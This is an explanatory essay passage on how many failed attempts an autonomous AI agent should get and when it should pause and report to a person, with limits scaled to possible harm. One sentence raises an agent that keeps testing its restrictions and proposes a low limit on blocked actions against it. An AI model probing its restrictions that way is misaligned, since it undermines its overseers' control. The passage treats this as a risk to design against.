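An agent that stops early will sometimes stop just before it would have succeeded. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a limit of 100 attempts finds about a third fewer solutions than a limit of 300. Some of AISI's hacking tasks took more than ten million tokens, and Fable 5 made about half of its speedrun improvement after the first day. A strict limit would have prevented these results without the user knowing.

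A limit can pause the work instead of ending it. If the agent pauses after every 100 attempts and the user lets it continue both times, it still gets its 300 attempts, and the user makes two decisions. If nobody answers, the agent can sit idle, as Claude Code did for hours in the speedrun. Anthropic also reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Fewer interruptions may be part of the reason, but more productive teams may also be more likely to choose auto mode.

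The user also needs enough information to decide well. A message that 100 attempts have failed does not help much, because the task could be either hard or impossible. The agent could list the approaches it has tried, what each failure ruled out and which ideas remain. If the last 30 attempts were variations on one idea, the user can suggest another or stop the agent. A person may notice in five minutes that a package is missing, while the agent might have used the rest of its budget trying to work without it.

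Another response is to set the limit on failed attempts according to the possible harm. An agent that tries new training recipes in a closed environment can fail thousands of times and waste little more than computing time, so a low limit would keep it from finding some solutions while adding almost no safety. An agent with access to customer accounts or the open internet should have to ask a person much sooner. Developers can also set a low limit on blocked actions while allowing many ordinary failures, so that the agent can search for a long time but cannot keep testing its restrictions.

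The objection is hardest to answer for unattended work. If an agent working overnight stops at one in the morning, the user loses the rest of the night, and some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The agent can recover part of that time by saving its progress and moving on to another task. Whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends on what the agent could have damaged before anyone woke up.
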